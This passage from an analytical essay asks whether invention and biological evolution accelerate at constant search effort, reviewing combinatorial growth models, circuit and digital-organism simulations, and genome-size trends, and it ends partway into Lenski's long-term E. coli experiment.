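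A new component changes the available moves in the same way. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) counts at least thirteen components in a satellite navigation system built from scratch. The builder needs only three if atomic clocks, satellites and receivers are already available. The finished system can in turn become a component of guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

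Fink and Teimouri measured how much this helps with three lists: 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies that combine some of 901 drugs. For simplicity, they ignored the order of letters and repeats. They calculated how many items on a list one can make, on average, from a random handful of components. Then they turned a combination, such as a pair of letters, into a single new component and repeated the calculation with a handful of the same size.

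Most combinations reduced the number of items one could make. Among those of up to five components, only about 3% of letter combinations and one in 6,600 ingredient combinations increased it, although 44% of drug combinations did. This is because every new component takes up space in the handful. A child who glues together Lego bricks that seldom belong together will finish fewer toys than one who glues nothing. Of the combinations that helped, 97% to 99% were themselves complete items, such as short words that occur inside longer ones. Fink and Teimouri increased the number of makeable items between 2-fold and 28-fold by choosing the best pair twenty times in a row.

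This is good evidence that the right additions bring many designs closer. It is weaker evidence about searching, because Fink and Teimouri could consult the list of words when they chose their pairs, and an inventor has no list of future inventions. They also compared finished lists, which don't show how quickly anyone found the items on them.

Whether new components keep leading to others depends on how many useful combinations there are. *Towards a physics of evolution* (Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, 2007) studies a model in which some pairs of existing elements produce a new one. Let r be the average number of pairs that can produce any given element, and V the share of all possible elements that already exist. Each new element then leads to roughly 2·r·V·(1−V) more. If r is 5, each new element leads to about 0.5 more when 5% of all possible elements exist, 1.6 at 20%, and 0.9 at 90%.

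Like k in Fermi's reactor, this number determines whether growth dies out or speeds up. Below 1 it dies out, and above 1 it speeds up until few elements are left to make. In this model, the same kind of stock can therefore stop growing or grow rapidly, depending on its size and on how many pairs are productive. That might explain why a long period of little growth could end suddenly. But the model assumes that every productive pair yields its element in the next round, however many pairs there are, whereas a searcher at constant effort can test only a limited number of them.

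### Insights that make many problems cheaper

Some additions to the stock make it easier to solve problems that their discoverers never thought of. Before calculus, mathematicians needed a separate trick to find the area under each new curve. Afterwards, they could apply the same few rules to most curves. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that the ribosome did something similar for evolution. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins according to genetic instructions, can make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it evolved. Once it existed, a change to a gene could produce a new protein without cells also having to evolve a new way to make it.

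An insight of this kind is probably the strongest of these effects, because it can make every later search in its field more likely to succeed. But a single insight gives a one-off gain, and progress speeds up again only if more insights follow. Yudkowsky pointed out that major insights have often led to others, but that nobody can repeat Newton's invention of calculus to get a calculus twice as powerful.

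A growing stock of knowledge can even make a general insight less likely. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number because this solves a problem in their environment. Later they evolve a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually they have so many special cases that the ability to add any two numbers would give them no further advantage, so they never evolve it. Similarly, an engineering firm with a good enough workaround for every common problem could fail to find a general rule, although people may look for one out of curiosity.

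### Circuits built from circuits

In a computer simulation, researchers can hold the search procedure fixed and control which results it keeps. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak did this with electronic logic in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). They began most runs with one component, a NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 0 only when both are 1.

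At each step, their program randomly wired together as many as twelve existing circuits and compared the results with a fixed list of almost ninety useful functions, such as adding two numbers. It kept any circuit that came closer to one of these functions than earlier circuits had, or that did the same job at a lower cost, and could then use it as a component in later steps.

In 250,000 steps, the basic version produced circuits including one that adds four-digit binary numbers. Arthur and Polak also tried a shorter list of functions, chosen because they lead up to addition. With that list, the program found an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Circuits with the same number of inputs and outputs as this adder can behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways, so random wiring from scratch had practically no chance of producing it. But when they removed only the full adder, which adds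 two digits and a carry, from the shorter list, the program couldn't find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

So in this world, keeping useful parts is far better than starting afresh. The evidence that the search also sped up is thinner. Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution* describes runs with long gaps in which little happens, followed by bursts. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with adders for two, three and four digits fairly soon afterwards. The program followed the same procedure throughout, so these bursts are acceleration at roughly constant effort. But new gaps followed them. With longer lists of functions, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a four-digit adder, and no run produced all of the complex circuits. Arthur and Polak did not report how the hit rate changed over a whole run, which one would need to estimate φ.

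Even with that figure, the answer would depend on the units. A four-digit adder is essentially a three-digit adder joined to a full adder, so once the program has both, each further digit is about equally hard to add. If each took the same number of steps, progress measured in digits would be steady. Measured in Yudkowsky's bits of optimisation, however, the same run would look explosive, because a two-digit adder is worth 48 bits, a four-digit adder 1,280 and an eight-digit adder 589,824.

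The list of functions also suited the method. Adders repeat the same pattern, which is also what let Hora copy his module. When Arthur and Polak gave the program random functions of similar size as goals, it often failed to build them, and random functions were also less useful for building other functions. Their results therefore apply to fields in which solutions to hard problems contain solutions to easy ones. This is true of much of engineering, though the exact share is unknown.

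### Digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran a similar test with evolution in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Their organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for computing time. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and began with identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. An organism that evolved one of nine logic functions received extra computing time, with more for harder functions. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings of digits and marks the positions where they match.

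When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did. Less searching can't explain the failures, because the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs. They tested 21.5 million different programs on average, against 12.2 million in the populations with all the rewards, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. The researchers also tried leaving one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, which suggests that populations needed some of the simpler functions as stepping stones but no particular one.

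In one population, the first program that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The program's parent could not perform EQU and differed from it by a single mutation. Earlier rewards for simpler functions had preserved most of the necessary instructions, so a design that had once been many mutations away needed only one more.

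But not every step towards EQU was an improvement. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU didn't work without it. A search that kept only improvements would have missed this route.

Most of the programs also grew longer before they evolved EQU, in one case to 356 instructions, so mutations had more instructions to change. But longer programs had more copying errors each time they reproduced, so some of the benefit may have come from a higher mutation rate rather than from better neighbours.

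Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that evolution could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply is fair for their purpose of showing that complex features can evolve this way, but it leaves open how often real landscapes offer such a path.

The comparison between the two groups shows that cumulative search can succeed where search without intermediate rewards fails, but not that evolution sped up within a population. The line of descent from the case study allows a rough check. It contained 45 beneficial mutations in the first 27,450 units of time, up to the appearance of EQU, and 62 in the remaining 72,550. As the stock grew, the rate of beneficial mutations fell by about half, from 1.6 per thousand units to 0.9. This is only one population, and it had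 just nine functions to find and had already found the most valuable one. The slowdown may therefore reflect the short list of rewards more than anything about evolution.

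## Can a fixed number of attempts exploit a growing number of combinations?

Ten items can form 45 pairs, and a hundred items can form 4,950. If 1% of pairs make something useful, the number of useful pairs rises from about 0.5 to about 50 as the stock grows tenfold. But an inventor who tries one random pair a day succeeds on about 1% of days with either stock, so having more useful pairs does not by itself produce the feedback Yudkowsky described.

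The larger stock does keep her from running out of pairs to try. With ten items, she has tried every pair after 45 days and has more likely than not found nothing. With a hundred, she has enough pairs for more than thirteen years. Each new item then adds at least a hundred pairs, of which at least one is useful on average, so she will probably keep making progress indefinitely, but at the same pace.

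### Attempts, hits and steps

We can write the pace of progress as a product:

progress per year = attempts per year × hit rate × step size

The hit rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the step size is how much the average success improves the result. Constant effort fixes the number of attempts, so progress can accelerate only if the hit rate or the step size rises. The hit rate rises if a larger share of combinations is useful or if the inventor gets better at picking useful ones.

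The hit rate can't go above 100%, so an inventor who makes one attempt a day can't make more than 365 discoveries a year, however many opportunities she has. If she starts with a hit rate of 1%, her discoveries can become at most a hundred times as frequent. After that, the total number of discoveries grows linearly at best. If A in the growth equation is that total, φ can't stay above 0 forever.

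This limit may be a long way off, though. A hit rate that starts at 1% and doubles every ten years reaches 100% after about 66 years, but one that starts at one in a million takes about 200 years. In a field where nearly every attempt fails, discoveries could keep becoming more frequent for a long time at constant effort.

With a fixed number of attempts, progress can keep accelerating permanently only if the successes add larger and larger amounts. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders has ten successes a year, and each raises the wheat harvest per hectare by 1%. The team's attempts and hit rate never change, but the harvest grows exponentially, by about 10.5% a year (φ = 1). The yearly gain rises because 1% of eight tonnes is more than 1% of two tonnes. If each success instead added a fixed 20 kilograms per hectare, the harvest would grow linearly.

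Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give annual rates between 3% and 65% for different technologies. They attribute the exponential growth to inventors combining existing ideas into new ones, and the different rates to how strongly a technology's components interact and how its performance scales with its design. But none of their variables measures the number of inventors or attempts, so we can't use their model to determine whether a fixed number of attempts would have produced the same growth.

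### A model in which every combination gets a try

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that could arise next, given what exists now, the "adjacent possible". Before anyone had invented rockets, for example, nobody could build a space station. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, which Kauffman co-wrote, turned this idea into an equation:

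M(t+1) − M(t) = P · [α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + …]

M is the number of kinds of goods at time t, and C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. P·αᵢ is the chance that a particular combination of i goods yields a new good in one period. A single good counts as a combination too, since people can modify it. The chances get smaller for larger combinations, and Koppl and colleagues set them to zero for combinations of more than four goods. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues call this approach the Theory of the Adjacent Possible in *Biocosmology* (2022).

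The equation produces a long period of little change followed by an explosion. If only pairs mattered, the number of new goods per period would grow roughly with the square of M, so φ would be about 2, which is enough for M to reach infinity in finite time. Koppl and colleagues use this to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their view, tinkering was bound to lead to a takeoff somewhere eventually, so we don't need a special cause such as English institutions or Calvinism.

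Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, worked out the timing for a version with random arrivals. In the simplest case, each combination of i items yields a new item at the rate P·αⁱ. If there are n items, the rates of all the combinations add up to

P · ((1 + α)ⁿ − 1)

Their example starts with 10 items, with α = 0.01 and P = 1. The formula gives a rate of about 0.10 new items per time unit, so the first new item takes almost ten time units on average. The rate rises to 1.7 with 100 items, 144 with 500, and about 21,000 with 1,000.

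The average wait for the next item is 1 divided by the rate. Adding up these waits from 10 items to infinity gives an expected time of about 242 units until the explosion, with a standard deviation of about 12. Roughly 195 of those units pass before the stock reaches 100 items. Going from 1,000 items to infinity takes only about 0.005 units.

The explosion doesn't depend on very large combinations. When Steel and colleagues allowed at most four items per combination, their simulations reached 5,000 items after about 250 time units on average. But the explosion isn't guaranteed if items can also be lost. When each item had a 1% chance of disappearing per time unit, three of ten simulated runs died out.

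Koppl and colleagues hold constant the chance that a given combination succeeds in a given period, but not the number of attempts. Every combination gets that chance in every period, so the number of attempts rises steeply as the stock of items grows. Ten items form 385 combinations of up to four, and a hundred items form about 4.1 million. Without the limit of four, the number rises from 1,023 to about 10³⁰. Their statement that the underlying process has been the same for at least 200,000 years therefore does not mean that effort was constant.

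Someone has to make all these attempts. Steel and colleagues put the number of different goods today in the billions. A billion goods form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so eight billion people would each have to try some 60 million pairs per period. For combinations of three, each person would have to try about 20 million billion. Steel and colleagues say that the falling values of αᵢ reflect how much harder it gets to find and test useful combinations as the number of goods grows. But αᵢ depends only on how many goods are in the combination, so a given pair is just as likely to yield something when there are a billion other goods as when there are ten.

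The equation for new goods also leaves out the number of people, so a village and a continent with the same goods would invent at the same pace. This simplification might be tolerable for the Stone Age, when people had few tools and a lot of time to try combining them. It is much less credible for the takeoff, which Koppl and colleagues want to explain. Their model matches world output from AD 1 to 2015 fairly well, but they chose its parameters to do so.

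### When testing becomes the limit

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) had already modeled growth when people can't try every combination of ideas. Weitzman compared invention to cross-pollinating existing plant varieties at an agricultural research station. He argued that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, and that we are unlikely to run short of potential ideas. His example was Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. The finished bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

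*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article that explains Weitzman's model, gives an example with 100 initial ideas in which 1% of pairs are viable. Researchers test all 4,950 pairs in the first round and find 49 new ideas. In the second round, the 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs. The table continues this calculation and compares it with one for a fixed team that can test at most 5,000 pairs per round.

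| Round | Pairs tested, no limit | Ideas after the round, no limit | Pairs tested, fixed team | Ideas after the round, fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 | 149 | 4,950 | 149 |
| 2 | 6,076 | 210 | 5,000 | 199 |
| 3 | 10,919 | 319 | 5,000 | 249 |
| 4 | 28,776 | 607 | 5,000 | 299 |
| 5 | 133,200 | 1,939 | 5,000 | 349 |
| 6 | 1,694,970 | 18,889 | 5,000 | 399 |

Both columns start from the same stock of ideas and have the same hit rate, so all of the acceleration in the unlimited case comes from extra tests. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for about 21 million tests, enough for the sixth round but not for the seventh, which has about 177 million pairs.

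In Weitzman's model, growth then becomes exponential rather than linear, because the research budget isn't fixed. New technologies raise income, and people spend part of that income on further research. The article compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, in which each animal has a fixed number of young. Growth stays exponential only if the share of viable combinations also stays constant. If combinations get harder to make work, growth can stop, and if they get easier, it can become infinite. With a constant budget and a constant share, the number of ideas would grow linearly, like the fixed team's.

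A team with spare capacity could still appear to accelerate at constant effort. Suppose the team can test a million pairs per round. It follows the unlimited column for five rounds, because it never has more than 133,200 pairs to test, and levels off only in the sixth. Its discoveries per round rise from 49 to 1,332 while its staff and budget stay the same. Anyone who measured effort by staff numbers would conclude that the slope had improved, but discoveries rose because the team tested more pairs.

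### One draw at a time

An urn model introduced in *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) is also based on Kauffman's adjacent possible, but it keeps the number of attempts constant by allowing only one per step. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (2020) sets out the model's rules.

An urn contains balls of different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. If she has drawn that colour before, she adds ρ more balls of it, so familiar colours become more likely. If the colour is new to her, she adds some copies of it and also ν + 1 balls in colours that were not yet in the urn, so each discovery makes others possible.

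We can work out how quickly new colours appear. Let D be the number of different colours she has drawn after t steps. Each discovery adds ν + 1 undrawn colours and uses up one, so the urn holds about ν·D balls of colours she has never drawn. As long as discoveries are rare, it holds about ρ·t balls altogether. The chance that the next draw is a discovery is the ratio of the two:

dD/dt = (ν·D) / (ρ·t)

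D then grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). If ν is 1 and ρ is 2, D grows with the square root of the number of draws, so she needs four times as many draws to make twice as many discoveries. This case corresponds to φ = −1 in the growth equation.

If ν is larger than ρ, the hit rate settles at a constant level above zero. For example, if ν is 3 and she adds one copy of every colour she draws, old or new, eventually half of all draws are discoveries. D then grows linearly, so φ = 0. Raising ν to 1,000 increases the hit rate only to 99.8%. No choice of numbers makes discoveries accelerate in the long run, because she can't discover more than one colour per draw.

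The new possibilities still make a large difference. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares this urn with an older one by Hoppe, in which one discovery doesn't help the next. In Hoppe's urn, the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, like the improvements of a baker who tries random recipes. So discoveries that lead to others can turn a severe slowdown into steady progress at constant effort, but not into explosive growth.

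A new colour isn't better than an old one, however, so the urn tells us nothing about step size.

### How much better is the best attempt?

To study step size, economists treat each attempt as a random draw from all possible techniques and assume that people use the best one found so far. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this approach to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. He proposed that breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances.

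*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that the odds for the baker who tries random recipes apply to any random search. After K draws, the next one has about a 1/K chance of being a record, whatever the distribution of quality among techniques. The distribution only affects how large each record is.

Kortum's result holds only if the quality of techniques follows a Pareto distribution, at least among the best techniques. The share of techniques with a quality above x is then x^(−β). Each record improves on the previous one by the same percentage on average, as permanent acceleration requires. But records also get rarer, and the quality of the best technique after K draws grows only as K^(1/β). If β is 5, each doubling of the total number of draws improves the best technique by about 15%. A team of fixed size takes twice as long for each doubling as for the previous one, so its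 percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

In the growth equation, a fixed team has φ = 1 − β. Its yearly gains rise only if β is below 1, which makes the spread so wide that the average quality of a draw is infinite. In the version of Kortum's model that Jones sets out, the spread of techniques stays fixed and effort grows. Percentage growth is steady because the number of draws grows exponentially, for instance because the number of researchers does. Kortum also allowed for a spread that shifts.

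The table shows the quality that only one in K draws exceeds, which is roughly the quality of the best of K draws. A team that makes 100 draws a year would need 1, 100 and 10,000 years to make the number of draws in the three columns.

| Spread of quality | 100 draws | 10,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws | Draws needed for steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
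| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Pareto (β = 2) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | An exponentially growing number |
| Log-Pareto | 10⁴³ | 10⁴³⁴³ | 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁴ | A constant number per year |

Only the last row gives exponential growth at constant effort. In a log-Pareto distribution, the logarithm of quality has a Pareto distribution, here with an exponent of 1. Each new record then has an even chance of being at least the square of the previous one. If the best technique has a quality of 1,000, the next record has an even chance of reaching a million. Jones derived this case to find out what it would take for a constant number of draws to produce exponential growth. He considers it an illustration of the method rather than a realistic model, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than there is.

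### Recipes and chicken ice cream

Jones used combinations to explain exponential growth without assuming a Pareto distribution. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to an early version of this idea that most combinations are bad, like chicken ice cream. Jones accepts this, and his model gives recipe quality a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, so excellent recipes are extremely rare. But N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, since each ingredient is either in a recipe or not. In the exponential case, the quality of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore in proportion to N. Productivity then grows exponentially as long as N does.

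N grows exponentially in the model because the population does, and with it the number of researchers, R. Jones assumes that they add ingredients to the cookbook at the rate

dN/dt = a · R^λ · N^φ

Here a is a constant, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. When R is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with N as the stock. Whether a fixed team speeds up depends on φ, which Jones requires to be below 1 but doesn't otherwise restrict. The enormous number of combinations determines only how much each new ingredient improves the best recipe, and doesn't make φ positive.

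Even this generously assumes that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. The next ingredient adds 1,024 recipes to a cookbook with ten ingredients, and about 10³⁰ to one with a hundred. A team that adds one ingredient a year therefore evaluates twice as many recipes each year as the year before, with the same staff and working hours. If it could evaluate only a fixed number of recipes a year, the best recipe would improve with the logarithm of time in the exponential case, and more slowly in the normal case.

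*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets Jones's researchers as sorting through the possibilities in their heads without effort and then working only on the promising ones. It compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind, as if an earlier examination had already removed them. This plausibly describes an expert, but it means that most of the searching is mental and nobody counts it.

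### Better aim and better starting points

Knowledge may raise the hit rate if it lets experts skip most of the useless combinations. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl examine how AI could help by predicting which combinations have the most potential. In their model, people get worse at searching the combinations as the number grows, so progress slows but never stops. The researchers doubt that AI can overcome this in the long run. Just 266 ideas can form about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

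A fixed number of attempts can't test every combination as the number of combinations grows, but researchers can still choose promising ones to try. A chemist who knows that two substances don't react can dismiss every mixture that relies on their reacting, without listing the mixtures. Knowledge of this kind could keep the hit rate from falling as the possibilities multiply. In a field where most attempts fail, it could raise the hit rate a great deal, though never above 1.

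Jones, and Kortum in the version with a fixed spread, also assume that the quality of a new attempt doesn't depend on how good the best technique already is. This suits a searcher who starts afresh each time, but the baker starts from her best recipe and changes one thing. Suppose a fixed team makes 100 attempts a year, each a variation on its best design, and one in twenty makes the design 2% better, however good it already is. The team has five successes a year, and its design improves by about 10.4% a year for as long as this continues. This requires each improvement to raise the quality of the designs around it in proportion, so that the twentieth year's variations are as likely to succeed as the first year's, but it doesn't require more attempts, a Pareto distribution or a growing number of combinations. The percentage growth would rise only if the variations became more likely to succeed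 or brought larger percentage gains as the design improved.

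## Did biological evolution speed up under steady selection?

In evolution, the stock of knowledge is the genes that living things carry. Search effort is the number of mutants that arise each year and how reliably natural selection keeps the better ones. If life improved faster and faster while both stayed about the same, evolution accelerated at constant effort. Nobody has a record of either over the whole history of life, so the evidence comes from fossils, the genomes of living species and bacteria in laboratory flasks.

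### New regions to search

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky interpreted several major events in the history of life as opening new regions of the search landscape. One was the arrival of multicellular animals. He thought the important step was controlled specialisation, in which cells with identical genes develop into different types. This made a vast range of new bodies possible, although mutation and selection worked as before. Neurons may then have allowed large moving animals to evolve, because they could carry signals from one side of the body to the other.

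These are good examples of one innovation leading to another, but they don't show that evolution sped up. The gaps between the five events on Hanson's list are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years. The last three get shorter, but a different list would have different gaps, and people disagree about which events to include. Yudkowsky's comment on the first single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) was "Meh, so what", while *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* calls the origin of the eukaryotic cell arguably the greatest jump in complexity in the history of life. A typical eukaryotic cell has about a thousand times the volume of a bacterium.

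The timing of such events may also be poor evidence of how difficult they were. Yudkowsky explained why in 2013, using an argument of Hanson's. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes far longer than five hours on average. The few who open all five will tend to have opened them at evenly spaced intervals, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. We are like those few, because we could only have evolved on a planet where every necessary step succeeded. If the major transitions were hard steps like these, we can't use their dates to judge whether the search was getting easier.

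### Does the genome grow exponentially?

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) makes a more quantitative case for acceleration. It argues that the genetic complexity of the most advanced organisms, measured by genome size, has doubled about every 376 million years. The measure counts only DNA that has a function and isn't a repeat of other DNA. Total DNA is a poor guide to complexity, since some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do.

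The argument rests on five data points from *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006). The table lists them, with genome sizes in millions of base pairs, the units of DNA. The last column gives the average time genome size took to double since the previous row. Prokaryotes are bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus.

| Group | First appeared (billion years ago) | Functional genome (million base pairs) | Time per doubling (million years) |
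|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3.5 | 0.5 | |
| Eukaryotes | 2.05 | 2.9 | 570 |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 | 230 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | 570 |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 | 200 |

The functional genome grew by about 1.7 base pairs per thousand years between the first two rows of the table, and by about 920 per thousand years between the last two. If search effort was constant and base pairs are the right unit, this is roughly the φ = 1 case of the growth equation, in which doubling the stock doubles the pace. But the doubling times go up and down, so the five points don't show whether percentage growth was steady, rising or falling.

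Sharov and Gordon proposed three kinds of feedback to explain the growth. First, a gene that improves the copying of DNA helps every other gene, including those that evolve later. Second, larger genomes contain more material for duplication and recombination. Third, larger genomes support more types of cells and chemical processes in which new genes can be useful. Only the third is clearly a matter of slope, because better copying improves the search process and more duplication increases the number of attempts. Sharov and Gordon didn't measure how much each contributed.

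Sharov's choice of data also favoured a rising line. He had no ancient genomes, so he used living species instead. For prokaryotes and eukaryotes he took the smallest genomes known, which belong to parasites that may have lost genes their ancestors had. He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates and he wanted to follow the most successful groups. But following the most successful groups can create a rising trend even if improvements become no easier to find. If genomes grew and shrank at random in every lineage, the largest one would still tend to get larger as the number of lineages increased.

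The journal published the reviewers' comments with the paper. Eugene Koonin objected that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, and that there is no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes grew during that time or since. He thought complexity rose quickly at first, then stalled, and rose again with the eukaryotes. Chris Adami called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that he had four marathon times that fell along a straight line, but that it would be foolish to use them to predict when he would break the world record.

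Adami was objecting mainly to Sharov's extrapolation. Sharov and Gordon extended the line back to a single base pair, which put the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013), in *Life After Earth*, pointed out that the dates of the groups are uncertain, by perhaps a billion years for the oldest, and that random errors in dates make a fitted line too flat. With a typical error of 500 million years, the true slope would be about 14% steeper, and the margin of error would include an origin on Earth. This undermines the claim about the age of life, but the corrected line still shows exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time of about 300 million years.

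The result also depends on the period fitted. *The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits an exponential to total genome size over roughly the last 560 million years and finds that it doubled about every 180 million years. Extending that curve back 3.8 billion years gives a genome of several hundred base pairs, whereas Sharov's curve gives about 180,000.

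Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, used total genome lengths from a large database and found a doubling about every 370 million years, close to Sharov and Gordon's figure. The larger dataset doesn't settle the matter, because he also dated living species by when their group first appeared and assumed that their complexity has hardly changed since. The growth rate also depends on the unit. In his data, a genome ten times as long has about nine times as many genes in prokaryotes but only about twice as many in eukaryotes. If genome length grew at a constant percentage rate throughout, the number of genes grew only a third as fast after eukaryotes appeared.

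Newer work on the earliest genomes fits Koonin's account better than a steady exponential. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that the most recent ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs. Sharov's line gives about 80,000 base pairs for that date. If the estimate is right, the genome hardly grew between that ancestor and Sharov's first eukaryote, two billion years later. But the estimate is uncertain. *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* (Crapitto, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) compared eight earlier reconstructions of this ancestor's genes and proteins and found that no two were even moderately similar.

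We would expect a long stall followed by rapid growth if eukaryotes opened up a new region of the landscape. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) propose how this happened in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*. Across 33,627 genomes, they found that average gene and protein lengths increase together until genes average about 1,500 base pairs. Beyond that, proteins stay at an average of about 500 amino acids, and genes lengthen almost entirely by adding sequences that don't code for protein. Muro and colleagues think it became too hard to find longer proteins that worked. Eukaryotes got around this by using the non-coding sequences to regulate genes, which made complex bodies possible.

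Protein length clearly levels off in their data, but their evidence that the search had become harder is weak. They divided the time since the common ancestor by average gene length and found that this ratio peaks near 1,500 base pairs. But any quantity that grows exponentially produces such a peak when it reaches about 2.7 times its starting value. They estimated a starting length of 554 base pairs, so the peak would fall near 1,500 whether or not the search had become harder. Exponential growth also doesn't require improvements to become easier. In their model, average gene length grows exponentially because random changes multiply a gene's length by a factor that averages slightly more than one.

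### Do more species make room for more?

New species can create opportunities for others. A new kind of tree can support new kinds of insects, which can support new parasites. This may have begun very early, since the last universal common ancestor probably produced substances that other microbes could live on. If each new species made room for more than one other, the number of species could grow exponentially without any change in how evolution works.

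Brent Emerson and Niclas Kolm tested this idea in 2005 with plants and arthropods (such as insects and spiders) in the Canary and Hawaiian islands. On islands with more species, a larger share of the species lived nowhere else, which suggested that diversity had helped new species form. Critics replied that populations may survive longer on some islands. Those islands would then accumulate more species, and each species would have more time to become distinct, even if diversity had no effect.

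The number of known families of marine animals in the fossil record rose quickly until about 450 million years ago, stayed roughly level for some 200 million years, and later rose well above that level. Species also compete for room, which at times seems to have cancelled out whatever opportunities they created. Even continued growth wouldn't be a clean example of acceleration at constant effort, because more species means more populations searching at once.

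### What else changed

Prokaryotes and eukaryotes have coexisted for about two billion years, so their rates of evolution can be roughly compared. Using the largest known genomes in each group, Sharov and Gordon estimated doubling times of 756 million years for bacteria, 1,080 million for archaea, and 376 million for the lineage that leads to mammals. Bacteria reproduce faster than animals and in far larger populations, so they test many more mutants each year. The number of attempts therefore can't explain the shorter doubling time in eukaryotes. A better slope could, but eukaryotes also differ from bacteria in other ways.

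Population size is one of these differences. Natural selection is less reliable in small populations, where chance has more influence on which genes survive. Sharov discusses work by Michael Lynch and John Conery, who argued that genomes grew as a passive result of this, because organisms became larger and their populations smaller. Sharov disagreed and thought selection for new genes could be equally important. If Lynch and Conery are right, longer genomes are partly a sign of weaker selection.

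Sex changed the search process too. *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* links the origin of sex to genome growth. Mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that came to live inside other cells, gave early eukaryotes enough energy to maintain larger genomes. The ancestors of eukaryotes had picked up pieces of DNA from other organisms, but this worked less well as genomes grew, which favoured sex. In this account, a larger genome changed the search process, so we can't attribute what happened afterwards only to further improvements becoming easier to find.

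The environment changed as well. Oxygen first became common in the atmosphere around 2.4 billion years ago, and its level probably rose again not long before large animals appeared. If a lack of oxygen had been holding animals back, their sudden spread doesn't mean that evolution had become better at producing new bodies. Changes in climate can have a similar effect. As one reader of *Life's Story Continues* noted, a new environment creates new easy improvements, so evolution can speed up just because the environment changed.

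The fossil record gets worse the further back we look. Old rocks are more likely to have eroded or melted, and soft-bodied organisms seldom leave fossils. Many early innovations are probably missing, so recent history would look more eventful even if evolution had always moved at the same pace.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

An experiment can control most of these factors. Since the late 1980s, Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of sugar solution. Every day, they transfer 1% of each population to fresh solution, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The bacteria don't have sex, and the temperature and food supply stay the same. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can thaw old bacteria and grow them in the same flask as newer ones. They measure fitness as the newer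 bacteria's growth rate divided by the older bacteria's in that shared flask.

Michael Wiser and colleagues analysed the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the curve that best fitted those data:

w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095

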